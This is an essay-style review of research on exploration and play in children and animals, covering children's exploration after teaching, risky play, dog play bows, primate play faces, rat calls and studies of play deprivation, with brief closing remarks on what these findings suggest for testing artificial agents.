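Adults can also discourage this kind of exploration without forbidding anything. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave eighty-five preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked when a child pulled out a yellow tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. The experimenter told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then demonstrated the squeak. With the others, she either gave the same demonstration but broke off to attend to something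 else, made the toy squeak as if by accident, or showed them nothing. She then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) | Seconds of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 | 119 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 | 180 |
| Apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 | 133 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 | 206 |

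Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result as sensible reasoning about the teacher. Let h be a hypothesis about the toy and d a demonstration. The learner updates by Bayes' rule, and a helpful teacher chooses demonstrations that make the learner believe the truth:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

Suppose a toy either only squeaks or squeaks and lights up, and a child thinks the two equally likely. If the child sees a squeak produced by accident, the chance of a light remains one half. Now suppose a teacher chooses what to show. If the toy has a light, the child would give the truth a probability of one half after seeing only the squeak, and a probability of one after seeing both effects. A teacher who picks demonstrations in proportion to those probabilities shows only the squeak one time in three. If the toy has no light, she always shows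 only the squeak. A child who understands how she chooses and sees only the squeak should therefore lower the chance of a light from one half to one quarter, since (1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. If the teacher anticipates this inference and the child takes that into account, the chance falls to one sixth.

The interrupted lesson is a useful comparison because it had the same eye contact and enthusiasm as the full one but gave children no reason to think the teacher had finished. In a second experiment, children who overheard the lesson given to another child explored less than those who overheard it given to a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues think children assume that other children know about as much as they do, and so treat a lesson meant for another child as if it were meant for them.

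This inference depends on how much the teacher knows. If the teacher knows all four functions, they will show them, and the child loses little by stopping there. But if the teacher knows only the squeak and speaks as if the toy did nothing else, a child who reasons sensibly will miss the other three. A child could be misled about danger in the same way by taking an adult's silence about a pond to mean that it was safe, though Bonawitz and colleagues did not test this.

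### Exploring at a cost

The children risked nothing by playing with those toys. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) added a risk of loss. Their game had sixteen blocks of four types (black spots, white spots, black stripes and white stripes). Three of the types were "zaffs". A player who put a zaff on a machine won a sticker, and one who put the fourth type on it lost two. Players could also put a block away, in which case they neither won nor lost stickers and didn't find out whether it was a zaff.

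A player who loses two stickers on a white striped block may conclude that all white blocks are bad, avoid white spotted ones from then on, and so never discover that those win stickers. If there were only one block of a type, trying it would gain stickers on average only if the chance of its being a zaff were above two thirds. But there are four blocks of each type, so trying the first one risks two stickers and can lead to a gain of four, which is worthwhile on average whenever the chance is above one third.

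In the third study, sixty-four children aged four to seven and forty-five adults guessed whether each of the first four blocks was a zaff. The age groups made similar guesses but acted differently. When participants expected to lose stickers on a block, the estimated chance that they would try it anyway was 76 percent for four- and five-year-olds, 29 percent for six- and seven-year-olds, and 6 percent for adults. The four- and five-year-olds were also much more likely than adults to end up with the correct rule for the blocks they had played with, but they didn't reliably apply it to blocks of a new colour.

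The children gained this knowledge but earned fewer rewards. The youngest group finished with 8.75 stickers on average, while adults, who played for virtual stars, finished with 11.16. This was partly because the children kept trying blocks they had good reason to think were bad. The adults played online for two cents a star, while the children played in a museum with an experimenter and real stickers, so the groups may have differed in more than age. But a fourth study suggests that the difference in learning came from the evidence each group gathered, since adults who received the kind of evidence children generate learned like children, and children who received adult-like evidence learned like adults.

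Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) write that there is growing evidence that children explore more, but that the cause of the later shift is unclear. In a follow-up, the student poster *How Is Children's Exploration Shaped by Alternative Actions?*, Murphy, Nevajdic and colleagues gave some of seventy-five children a second machine that lit up yellow for any block, at no risk. These children put fewer blocks on the risky zaff machine and were worse at identifying its rule. This suggests that children aren't only after information, and that part of the risky machine's appeal was that it did something. A harmless alternative could be a simple way to reduce risky experiments, but here it also reduced what the children learned.

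### The argument over risky play

A fall from a tree is a harsher penalty than lost stickers. The Norwegian researcher Ellen Sandseter uses the term risky play for thrilling play that could cause physical injury, such as climbing high, going fast, using sharp tools or wandering out of adults' sight. She and Leif Kennair argued in 2011 that children seek out risks close to the limit of what they can manage, and that this teaches them to cope and reduces fears they no longer need. On this view, adults who remove every risk also prevent children from getting this practice.

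The Canadian Paediatric Society took a similar position in its 2024 statement on outdoor risky play. The statement distinguishes risks, which a child can see and decide whether to take, from hazards, which a child can't be expected to recognise or handle. For example, a high branch is a risk, while a rotten one is a hazard. The society advises adults to deal with the hazards and to keep children as safe as necessary rather than as safe as possible.

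The infants at the drop-off offer some support. Among the twelve-month-olds, those with more practice at their way of moving, whether crawling or walking, judged drops far better. Across all the infants, those with more experience attempted fewer impossible drops, even after Karasik and colleagues allowed for age. This is a correlation over a few months of crawling and walking, so it may not apply to a seven-year-old climbing trees. Direct evidence on older children is thinner. Mariana Brussoni and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and found mostly positive links between risky outdoor play and health, but the most common benefit was physical activity, which doesn't show that children became better at judging risk.

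The case for caution rests on injury counts. In a New Zealand study published in 1996, David Chalmers and colleagues found that children who fell from playground equipment were about four times as likely to be injured if they fell from more than 1.5 metres. Andrew Howard and colleagues reported in 2005 that injuries fell by about 30 percent at Toronto schools that replaced equipment failing a safety standard, but rose at schools that kept their existing equipment. Neither study measured what children learned on the higher or older equipment, so neither shows whether the greater risk of injury came with more learning.

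Much of the disagreement shrinks once risks, which children can judge, are distinguished from hazards, which they cannot. A six-year-old can judge how high a platform is but not how hard the ground beneath it is, and softening the ground leaves the climb unchanged. The remaining dispute is about height and speed, which make play both thrilling and dangerous. Settling it would take studies that track both injuries and judgement in the same children.

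In the meantime, an adult decides where the child can explore. Adults can encourage exploration as well as restrict it, as the mothers in Ainsworth's study did by staying in the room. Relying on an adult helps only if the child heeds the adult, which the new walkers often failed to do, and if the adult knows more than the child about the particular danger. The same two conditions would apply to an artificial agent that defers to a human supervisor.

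## How do players show that they are only playing?

In rough play, much of the danger comes from the playmate. Wrestling puppies bite with the same teeth they would use in a fight, so each has to judge whether the other's next bite is serious.

The best-known account is the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's, in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). He had watched two young monkeys at a zoo go through the motions of a fight without fighting, and concluded that they must be exchanging a message that means "this is play". He called this metacommunication, or communication about how to take other messages or actions. On his account, a playful nip stands for a bite, but it "does not denote what would be denoted by the bite". A real bite expresses hostility, but the animal being nipped has to take recognisably the same action as friendly.

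The idea that animals signal to each other that they are playing is plausible but hard to test. In *The Communication of Play Intention*, the biologist Marc Bekoff quotes the primatologist Stuart Altmann's 1967 complaint that no theory of metacommunication was precise enough to tell researchers when they were looking at a case of it. Still, the idea does make predictions. If a posture signals that a bite is harmless, players should use it mostly around bites that a partner could misread, the partner should react to it, and play should turn into fighting more often when a player can't produce the signal. Researchers have looked for evidence of the first prediction mainly in dogs and their relatives, and they have tried to test the third by removing a signal in rats.

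### The play bow

A dog bows by crouching on its forelegs with its rump in the air, often wagging its tail or barking. In a preliminary study, Bekoff had found that dogs, wolves and coyotes bowed to start play and then bowed again at what looked like random moments. *Play Signals as Punctuation* (Bekoff, 1995) examined the timing of these later bows with more data. Bekoff was especially interested in the bite-shake, in which an animal bites its partner and rapidly shakes its head from side to side. Canids also do this when they fight and hunt, so a partner has reason to be alarmed.

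Bekoff used films and notes of ten adult pet dogs running free, and of four infants each of dogs (beagles), wolves and coyotes. The infants were three to seven weeks old, hand-reared and housed singly. Each met the same littermate for fifteen minutes a day in a walled arena 1.5 metres square. He coded thirty-five kinds of action and included only bouts that had begun with a bow. He then counted how many bows came immediately before or after a bite-shake, and how many came next to a plain bite, gentle mouthing, or standing over the partner.

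| | Bows just before a bite-shake | Bows just after a bite-shake | Bows next to one of the three other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 43% | 31% | 15% |
| Wolves | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Coyotes | 48% | 44% | 6% |

In dogs, 74 percent of bows came just before or after a bite-shake, compared with 79 percent in wolves and 92 percent in coyotes. Bekoff also found that a larger share of bite-shakes than of milder actions had a bow beside them, which suggests that the pattern was not simply due to frequent bite-shaking. He concluded that the bow works like punctuation, with the animal signaling to its partner that it still wants to play, whatever it has just done or is about to do.

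The coyotes fit this reading well. Coyote pups fight over rank much more than young dogs or wolves, so their play is more likely to go wrong, and their bows were the most concentrated around bite-shakes. They also bowed more often after standing over a partner, which asserts dominance among coyote pups but not among beagles or wolves of that age. One dominant female tried forty times to get her brother to chase her. She succeeded once, on the only occasion when she had bowed first. (One success is an anecdote, however neat.)

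Bekoff pooled the actions of a few animals and compared the totals, which one animal that bowed often could have greatly influenced. His results also seem to conflict. He reports that in every group, bite-shakes were more often followed by a bow than preceded by one. Yet in dogs and coyotes, more bows came before bite-shakes than after, and both can't be true of the same set of bows and bites. Perhaps he counted the bow that opened each bout in one calculation but not the other. The conflict doesn't affect the overall clustering, but it leaves unclear whether the bow is more like a warning or an apology.

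### Older dogs and wolves

Two decades later, Byosiere and Espinosa (2016), in *Investigating the function of play bows in adult pet dogs*, examined 414 bows by sixteen dogs, nearly all adults, that a research group had filmed outdoors over ten years. They recorded what both dogs did immediately before and after each bow. Bowers did not bite, tackle or charge more than their partners did at those times, contrary to what we would expect if bows excuse aggression. Typically both dogs stood still before the bow, and afterwards they ran together, or the bower ran off and its partner gave chase. Ordinary bites made up only 99 of the 1,656 actions, and bowers bit about as often before bowing (27 times) as after (26). No bite-shakes occurred immediately before or after any of the bows.

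Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, then applied the same coding to younger animals. Dog puppies resembled the adults, with a pause before the bow and a chase after it, but wolf puppies did not. When a wolf pup bowed, its partner was often standing still and was no more active afterwards. The wolf pups were the only animals in the two studies that showed any hint of Bekoff's pattern, as the bowers bit thirteen times just before a bow and seven times just after. Byosiere and colleagues rate the case for clarification in wolves as "maybe", which is generous because a fair coin would split twenty tosses at least that unevenly about one time in four.

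| Study | Animals | Bows | Bite-shakes next to a bow | What usually surrounded a bow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekoff | 10 adult dogs; 4 dog, 4 wolf and 4 coyote pups aged 3–7 weeks | Not reported | Next to 74–92% of bows | Bite-shakes |
| Byosiere and Espinosa | 16 dogs, nearly all adult | 414 | None | A pause, then running or chasing |
| Byosiere and colleagues | 10 dog puppies aged 2–5 months | 136 | None | A pause, then a chase |
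| Byosiere and colleagues | Wolf puppies aged 3–8 months | 69 | None | A still partner that stayed inactive |

The obvious explanation for the disagreement is age. Byosiere and Espinosa cite earlier work by Camille Ward and colleagues in which bite-shakes made up 13 percent of dogs' mock attacks and self-handicapping at three to eight weeks, 4 percent at ten to twenty-three weeks, and none after twenty-seven weeks. Dogs that no longer bite-shake don't need bows to clarify their bite-shakes, so the two later studies couldn't test Bekoff's main result. They tested the broader claim that bows clarify rough behaviour in general, and found no support for it in dogs. But age doesn't explain everything, since Bekoff reports no differences between his adult dogs and his puppies, though he doesn't report how many of the bows came from adults.

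The coding method may also have affected the results. Byosiere and colleagues recorded only the single action immediately before each bow, and they counted any stillness of at least a second and a half as a pause. If one puppy bit too hard, both froze, and the biter then bowed, the record would show the pause and the bow but not the bite. The same bow could therefore both restart play and smooth over an offence. Their category of "offensive" behaviour also included chasing, which a partner is unlikely to mistake for an attack. The adult sample was uneven, since four pairs produced three quarters of the bows and one dog produced nearly half.

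The evidence supports only a fairly narrow version of the punctuation claim. Very young canids probably bow before or after the bites that look most like real attacks, but this rests on one small study that nobody seems to have repeated at the same ages. In older dogs, the bow mostly restarts a stalled game. This fits the part of Bekoff's message that says "I still want to play", but not the part about excusing a bite.

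Pellis and Pellis have suggested that the bow may not be a signal at all, just a good stance from which to attack or escape. The adult dogs often ran away after bowing, but there had been little to run from before the bow. In 409 of the 414 cases the two dogs could see each other, and in three of the other five the bower barked, as though to get its partner's attention. But dogs at play face each other much of the time, so the figure of 409 would be more convincing if we also knew how often they face each other when neither is bowing.

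### Faces, calls and gestures

Many primates and carnivores open their mouths wide when they play. In *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals*, Davila-Ross and Palagi (2022) compared this play face in six kinds of carnivore, including meerkats and sun bears, with the primate version and found that the two used comparable muscles. They think both versions have a common origin, perhaps in play biting, and that the mouth-opening movement became exaggerated over evolution until it worked as a signal by itself. That would fit Bateson's account, because the signal would have come from a bite but would no longer involve biting.

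Animals that make play faces often play for longer, but this doesn't show that the faces prevent real fights. In *Play face in Japanese macaques reflects the sender's play motivation*, Iki and Kutsukake (2022) analysed 113 filmed play fights between young macaques in which they could see both players' faces at the start. Both players made the play face in 56 fights, one did in 28 and neither did in 29. Using a statistical model, they estimated that play lasted about 2.4 times as long when both made the face as when neither did. When only one did, play wasn't reliably longer than when neither did.

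Iki and Kutsukake also tested whether macaques use the play face to make risky play safer. A partner is more likely to scream at a playful attack from an older or higher-ranking monkey, so these attackers should have the most need to reassure. But being older or higher-ranking than the partner made no reliable difference to whether a monkey made the face, although older juveniles were more likely to make it in general. The researchers conclude that the face reflects eagerness to play, and that macaques may not be using it to persuade anyone. It can still inform a partner, whether or not the monkey intends it to. Every play fight in the sample stayed friendly, so the study can't show whether play faces keep play from turning into a real fight.

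Other observations also leave open whether play signals are intentional. Davila-Ross and Palagi report that chimpanzees and bonobos change their play faces when the mother of an infant playmate is nearby, which suggests some sensitivity to an audience. They also describe a young chimpanzee who pulled her father's hair to get him to play. When he ignored her, she gave up, lay down by herself and started making play faces at nobody.

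Rats don't open their mouths in play, but they do make calls at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. Some of this calling looks more like excitement than a message. *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* reports that rats that have played even once call more while waiting behind a screen for a partner than during the play itself. Burke, Kisko and colleagues (2017), in *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior*, studied young rats waiting alone and found that certain calls went with running and jumping and others with slower movement. But other rats do respond to the sound. When Wöhr and Schwarting (2007), in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, played recordings to young rats, the rats approached when they heard 50-kHz calls but not when they heard 22-kHz calls.

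The most direct test is to remove the calls, which researchers have done by operating on rats so that they can't produce ultrasound. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* reports that when unfamiliar adult males met, their play was more likely to escalate into aggression if one of them was mute. This is better evidence for Bateson's idea than any of the work on bows or faces, because the experimenters changed the signal and the outcome changed with it. But the surgery doesn't fully isolate the effect of play calls, because it also removes the 22-kHz calls that rats give when distressed, and a partner that doesn't hear those may not know when to stop.

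Great apes have a much larger set of signals. López-Valdés and Platas-Neri (2026), in *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes*, collected 398 from 29 studies, including pirouettes, claps, splashing water and offering the belly. They asked whether apes inherit these signals or develop them through repeated interaction. If inheritance were the main influence, closely related species should have the most similar signals. But chimpanzees and bonobos are very close relatives, and their signals were among the least alike. Gorillas' signals were more similar to those of Sumatran orangutans than to those of either species. Age accounted for more of the variation. Infants and juveniles generally had the widest range of signals, and adolescents had a narrower one. In most species the range widened again in adult females, perhaps because mothers play with their young.

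Most of the studies covered chimpanzees, so some differences between species may only reflect how long people have watched each one. López-Valdés and Platas-Neri also left out vocal signals and didn't examine whether the invitations worked. Still, if apes develop many of their invitations as they grow up together, a newcomer might not understand all of them at first.

### Holding back

Players also restrain themselves, and this may matter more than the signals, because no signal would work for long if the bites that followed it drew blood. In self-handicapping, a stronger player holds back or puts itself at a disadvantage. Pellis and Pellis and their colleagues have studied in detail how several species do this.

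A pinned rat's counterattack succeeds about 30 percent of the time if the rat on top keeps its hind feet on the ground. Sometimes the rat on top climbs onto its partner with all four feet, which makes it unsteady, and the success rate rises above 70 percent. Rats never climb on like this in serious fights.

Degus, South American rodents, wrestle at full strength when playing but hold back after they have won. A degu that knocks its opponent over in a serious fight goes on to bite in about 97 percent of cases. In play it attacks in only 13 percent, and it often stands there while its partner gets up. Young Visayan warty pigs push as hard as they can and follow up any advantage, but they stop when the loser runs away, crouches or turns aside. A pig that gives in like this then starts a playful attack of its own in 30 percent of cases.

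Restraint may also work as a signal, and a more reliable one than a bow, because a dog can bow whatever it intends to do next. A dog that rolls onto its back really is exposed for a moment, and a bite that doesn't hurt is good evidence that the biter isn't trying to hurt. Bekoff also suggests that play sequences are much more varied than real fights and that this variety may help keep the mood playful.

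Holding back allows the players to take turns winning. Altmann proposed in 1962 that play stays playful only when each partner has an equal chance of winning, which researchers call the 50:50 rule. In computer simulations by Lee Dugatkin and Bekoff, play fights were more likely to become serious the further they moved from an even chance. Dogs and several other species keep playing even when one partner wins most of the time, but play tends to break down when one partner always wins.

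Being able to stop also protects a weaker player. The coyote pup turned his sister down thirty-nine times out of forty. A warty pig ends an attack on itself by fleeing. The dogs that Byosiere and Espinosa watched had often chosen their partners, while experimenters had put Bekoff's pups together in a small arena. Byosiere and Espinosa think this may be one reason the bows differed. A pup with nowhere to go might need more reassurance, although nobody has tested that.

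### When play turns into a fight

Children's rough play seems to become a real fight only rarely. But even if the rate were just 1 percent, a playground with three hundred play fights a day would have about three that turned serious.

Rough play seems to lead to aggression more often among children whom their classmates reject than among popular ones, a difference that an average across all children would hide. Rejected children may mistake friendly shoves for attacks, or use play as cover for hurting someone. Their classmates may also assume they mean harm and hit back sooner. We can't tell these explanations apart from this pattern alone.

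Counting such fights requires observers to tell play from fighting, which is hard. Cordoni and Norscia (2024), in *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play*, describe work by Michael Boulton, who found that adults often mistook children's real fights for play and vice versa. Researchers who watch a whole episode, including whether the children stay together afterwards, should do better than a teacher glancing across a playground. But an onlooker's impression isn't a reliable guide to what the players understand.

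The distinction also becomes less clear with age. Cordoni and Norscia report that adolescents hold back less and swap roles less often, and some use play fighting to show their strength or dominate a companion. Both players may understand Bateson's message that the punches are "only play" and still be seriously competing over who is stronger.

### False signals

If a bow makes a partner relax, a dog could bow and then attack. No one seems to have reliably counted how often this happens. Byosiere and Espinosa found that bowers were no more likely to make mock attacks after a bow than before it, and Bekoff mentions unpublished data in which play followed bows much more often than fighting did. But researchers usually study signals in sessions that stayed playful, as Iki and Kutsukake did, which excludes the cases in which a signal might have been false.

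There is a theoretical reason to expect few of them among animals that meet often. Let *b* be what a player gains from one honest session, *c* what it gains from one successful deception, and *w* the chance, after each session, that the two will meet again. An honest player can expect

b + wb + w²b + … = b / (1 − w)

Suppose an animal gains *b* from each honest play session and *c* from a single deception, after which its victim refuses to play with it again. If *w* is the chance that the two meet again after each session, honest play yields an expected total of b / (1 − w). Honesty is therefore the better strategy when b / (1 − w) > c, or equivalently when w > 1 − b/c. If one deception is worth five honest sessions, the chance of meeting again has to be above 0.8. Littermates easily exceed that, but two strangers might not.

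The calculation makes three strong assumptions, which indicate when a play signal deserves trust. First, the victim must understand that the signal was false. A partner that can't tell a cheat from a clumsy friend will either forgive too much or give up good playmates, and Boulton's adults show how easily an outsider gets this wrong. Second, the victim must be able to refuse, because the cheat loses nothing by cheating again if its partner can't leave. Third, the two must expect to meet again, or the cheat's reputation must reach its next partner.

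Evidence for this last condition is mixed. The mute rats whose play turned aggressive were strangers, but so were the rats they were compared with. Stephanie Himmler and colleagues found in 2016 that young rats swap roles about as often with strangers as with littermates, so rats don't seem to need to expect another meeting to play fair. Perhaps young rats in the wild rarely meet a rat they won't see again, and so never evolved to treat strangers differently. An artificial agent that announces it is "only experimenting" would often lack that background of repeated meetings, since it may deal with someone only once. Even an honest signal doesn't protect a bystander who never saw it or never agreed to play.

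## Does play make animals safer or more capable later?

Play uses energy and can be fatal, as the fur seal pups show. If it has no lasting benefit, an adult who stops children from playing takes away only some fun, and an engineer who forbids an agent to explore may lose just as little. But if young animals learn something through play that they can't easily learn otherwise, preventing it does harm that only appears later, possibly as an accident.

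Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001), in *Mammalian Play*, proposed that play teaches animals to cope when things go wrong, whereas many people assume it teaches a skill, such as hunting in kittens that pounce on string. On their account, a playing animal switches rapidly between well-controlled movements and movements that make it lose its balance or its advantage. A rat that climbs onto its pinned partner, for instance, gets practice at being toppled. Špinka and colleagues call this training for the unexpected, and expect it to give animals more ways to recover from a slip or a fall and to help them cope emotionally with sudden stress.

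This hypothesis and the idea of skill practice lead to different predictions. An animal practising a skill should try to perform it well, whereas an animal training for surprises should also make awkward moves that it would never use outside play. If play is training for surprises, animals that never played should have the most trouble with unexpected events, even if their routine behaviour is nearly normal. The hypothesis also doesn't require that youngsters that play-fight a lot win more fights as adults. Špinka and colleagues set out twenty-four predictions and compared them with those of four rival hypotheses.

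Some early support comes from infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers. *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Himmler, 2014) describes work from the 1970s in which some of these mothers stood still and others moved around the cage on an irregular schedule, sometimes hitting the infant or retreating without warning. Monkeys raised with a moving mother later approached other monkeys more readily, threatened them less and mated more successfully. This fits the idea that young animals benefit from mild surprises. However, the infants also played more with the moving mothers, so the surprises may not have caused these benefits.

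### Rats without playmates

Most of the experiments deprive young rats of play by housing them alone for some or all of the time between weaning (at about 23 days) and sexual maturity (at about 60 days). According to Pellis and colleagues, these rats are more anxious in frightening situations, overreact to harmless contact, have trouble coordinating their movements with a partner and do worse on problem-solving tasks. When they meet a dominant rat, they also move about impulsively, leave a safe place and fail to submit. St John Wallis and colleagues cite an experiment in which isolated rats later suffered more injuries from an aggressor than other rats did.

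A rat living alone has nobody to huddle with, groom or sniff, so its deficits may not come from the lack of play. Researchers in the 1970s partly addressed this problem by giving isolated rats company for an hour a day, about as long as young rats normally spend playing. An hour with another juvenile prevented many of the deficits, but an hour with an adult did not. The young rats sniffed, groomed and huddled with both kinds of companion but played only with other juveniles. However, juveniles also differ from adults in other ways, such as being less intimidating.

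Newer experiments have had mixed results. St John Wallis and colleagues describe one on reversal learning, in which one choice stops earning a reward and another starts to. Isolated rats adapted poorly, and an hour of daily play partly restored their flexibility. But play did not restore the weakened inhibitory signals in their medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps suppress inappropriate responses. Isolation itself, rather than the lack of play, may have weakened these signals, or an hour may have been too short.

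*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* separates play from company in a different way. Some rats lived alone, while others lived behind a barrier that prevented play but allowed some social contact. Males from both groups mounted females less often as adults, after as little as two weeks without play. Females did worse on an empathy test during the deprivation and were hyperactive soon after it, but the other tests showed no effect on them.

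*Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* tested whether isolation worsens the problems of rats that lack a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia. The researchers expected that it would, but isolating rats for the three weeks when they play most had only "modest behavioural consequences". Human handling may replace part of what a playmate provides, since *Adolescent tickling incorporating handling is associated with reduced stress- and fear-related behaviors* links tickling to less fearful behaviour in isolated male rats. Play deprivation does seem to harm rats, but how much depends on their sex, the test and what else they go without.

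Some of the brain changes in isolated rats probably come from a lack of company rather than a lack of play. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes an experiment in which young rats lived with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults, which don't play with juveniles. According to Pellis and colleagues, a single playmate was enough to change the branching of nerve cells in the medial prefrontal cortex. In the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, branching depended on having several companions, whether or not they played.

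Popular accounts tend to blame both changes on a lack of play, including Dingfelder's *The evolutionary case for a little roughhousing* (2025). Dingfelder also writes that cells in the medial prefrontal cortex of play-deprived rats have too few branches. St John Wallis and colleagues write instead that play prunes branches in frontal areas, which would leave deprived rats with too many.

Pellis and colleagues think that play strengthens the prefrontal cortex's control over regions that drive fear and stress. They note that rats react less strongly to uncontrollable stress if they have already experienced mild stress that they could control, and that play fights provide plenty of this milder stress. But they say the proposed link still needs testing, and in preliminary data they saw no change in the structure of cells in the amygdala, one of the regions the prefrontal cortex would have to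 control.

### Interrupting ground squirrels

In *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) reduced play among wild Belding's ground squirrels in a Californian mountain meadow, without isolating any of them. Young squirrels of this species play mostly with littermates, mainly in their first two weeks above ground.

The researchers randomly assigned twenty-one litters to three equal groups. In the first group, whenever the young squirrels played, an observer walked towards them until they stopped playing. In the second, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but let any play finish first. The observer left the third group alone. The researchers measured caution by having a person walk towards each squirrel at a metre a second from about twenty metres away, and recording how close the person was when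 the squirrel noticed and when it fled. They tested each squirrel within three days of its coming above ground and again at twelve to fourteen days. The final sample was 115 squirrels.

| | Left alone | Disturbed when not playing | Disturbed when playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play interactions per hour | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Average length of play (seconds) | 20.9 | 21.5 | 9.7 |
| Flight distance in the first test (metres) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
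| Flight distance in the second test, as a multiple of the first | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Noticing distance in the second test, as a multiple of the first | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the averages suggests that the squirrels disturbed during play spent about a quarter as much time playing as those left alone. By the second test, they fled at roughly 8.5 metres, compared with about 10.5 metres for the other two groups. The difference in how much flight distance grew was clear (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests), but the difference for noticing distance just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060).

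The squirrels might instead have become less cautious because they got used to people. The researchers walked towards them both to interrupt play and to measure caution, so animals that had often seen a person approach and do no harm might have become slower to flee. The group disturbed when not playing is a partial check, because it saw a person walk by twelve times an hour. A litter of six whose members each played about twice an hour would have attracted only six or seven approaches. Mere exposure to people therefore doesn't explain the result well. But a person who heads straight for a squirrel may do more to get it used to people than one who walks past, so a test with a model hawk or a recorded alarm call would be more conclusive.

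The effective sample is also smaller than the number of animals, because the researchers randomised whole litters and littermates resemble each other. But even if each litter counts as one data point, with seven in each of the three groups, the difference in flight distance is too large to attribute easily to chance.

The researchers did not compare survival, so we don't know whether play made the squirrels safer. Fleeing early also takes time that a squirrel could spend eating. They ran the second test just as the play period was ending, so they did not learn whether the effect lasts into adulthood. In earlier correlational work on the same species, squirrels that played more became bolder in exploring unfamiliar places and more cautious about an approaching person. If play causes both changes, its effect on young squirrels' caution depends on the situation.

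### Flexibility in captivity

St John Wallis and colleagues argue that play could improve the later lives of captive animals by making them better able to change what they do and to recover from stress. They combine the idea that play trains animals for the unexpected with a theory from human psychology that good moods widen the range of actions a person considers. An animal that has enjoyed getting out of small difficulties might also expect to cope with the next one.

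They call the support for this preliminary, and the trials they cite had mixed results. In three trials with children, play sessions improved performance on tasks that required switching between rules. One of these used a single nine-minute session of physical play. Two other trials, of five and six weeks, found no effect. The successful trials tested children only at the end of the programme, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

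The animal results are just as mixed. An hour of play a day prevented otherwise play-deprived hamsters from becoming unusually submissive after a defeat. But laboratory mice that were more playful when young later showed more anxiety and explored less. Other mice with regular access to a larger, more interesting cage became less aggressive and less anxious, but performed more stereotypies in their home cages, possibly because those cages now seemed dull by comparison. St John Wallis and colleagues add that skills learned in a rich environment may not help in a barren one.

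### The meerkats that played less

Lynda Sharpe looked for benefits of play in wild Kalahari meerkats and found hardly any (*Meerkats At Play*, Natural History, 2007). She followed forty-five pups from eight litters throughout their lives, and the amount they played varied a good deal. One pup, Mimi, played twice as often as her littermate Elf, but attacked her littermates over food just as often as Elf did. Pairs of pups were as likely to fight within ten minutes of playing together as at other times. Pups that played often did not babysit more or stay with the group longer.

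The results on fighting are the strongest evidence against the idea that play is skill practice. Sharpe (2005) reports in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* that play fighting did not improve a meerkat's later fighting. The animals that fought their way to the dominant breeding position had played no more, and won no more play fights, than the littermates they defeated. Winning that position largely determines which meerkats breed, so if play fighting taught them to fight, the benefit should have been visible.

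Sharpe's conclusion that play was unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal goes too far. Pellis and colleagues cite a study of wild marmots in which juveniles that played more were more likely to become dominant later. Species also differ in what their play could teach. Rats at play aim for the nape, which is a target in courtship, but in a serious fight they bite the rump and flanks. Other animals use much the same moves in play and in serious fights, so practice might help them more.

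Sharpe's meerkat results are weak evidence against the hypothesis that play trains animals for the unexpected, because she didn't test it and it doesn't predict that playful animals become better fighters. A suitable test would have compared how playful and less playful meerkats reacted to something sudden, such as a burrow collapsing or an unfamiliar predator. Sharpe thought, partly because of research on rats, that the most likely function of play was to promote growth of the cerebral cortex.

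### Spare food and time

Play may also have begun without any benefit, according to Burghardt's surplus resource theory. A young mammal whose parents feed and protect it has energy and time to spare, and may have a brain complex enough for it to get bored. Bits of adult behaviour, such as chasing or mounting, appear before the animal has any use for them. If they do little harm, they can persist even though they don't help the animal survive. On this account, natural selection exaggerates the behaviour and makes it useful only later, and only in some lineages.

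The distribution of play fits this account. Biologists have found play in only about five of the roughly thirty major animal groups. Pellis and colleagues conclude that the ancestor of mouse-like rodents probably had moderately complex play fighting, which became more elaborate in some descendants and almost disappeared in others. If play were essential for coping with surprises, the species that almost lost it should have fared much worse. The meerkats Sharpe studied also played more when they took in more energy, as one would expect if animals play when they have energy to spare.

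The theory is also a reason to doubt many of the field studies that did find benefits. Bear cubs that play more are more likely to survive to weaning, but being well fed might cause both. The squirrel experiment largely avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose which litters would play less.

But play that starts as a by-product can later become useful, as Burghardt's theory allows. This seems to have happened in rats, but may not have in mice. Pellis and Pellis suggest that mice gain less because most of their play is running and jumping, and because their brains may control it in a simpler way. So the benefits of play may differ between species, and even between kinds of play in the same species.

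### What a ban on exploration would cost an agent

If something like the training hypothesis holds for artificial agents, an agent that never explores could do its routine work well and still handle surprises badly. A household robot that has only held dry cups might crush a wet one when it starts to slip. To test this, researchers could give two agents the same amount of experience, include small, recoverable mishaps in only one agent's training, and then expose both to a fault that neither had met. If the amount of experience differed, the agent trained with mishaps might do better simply because it had seen more. Comparisons of isolated rats with rats that had company have the same problem. The researchers should also record what the agents damage and how soon they back away from danger, since an agent can cause damage and still finish its task.

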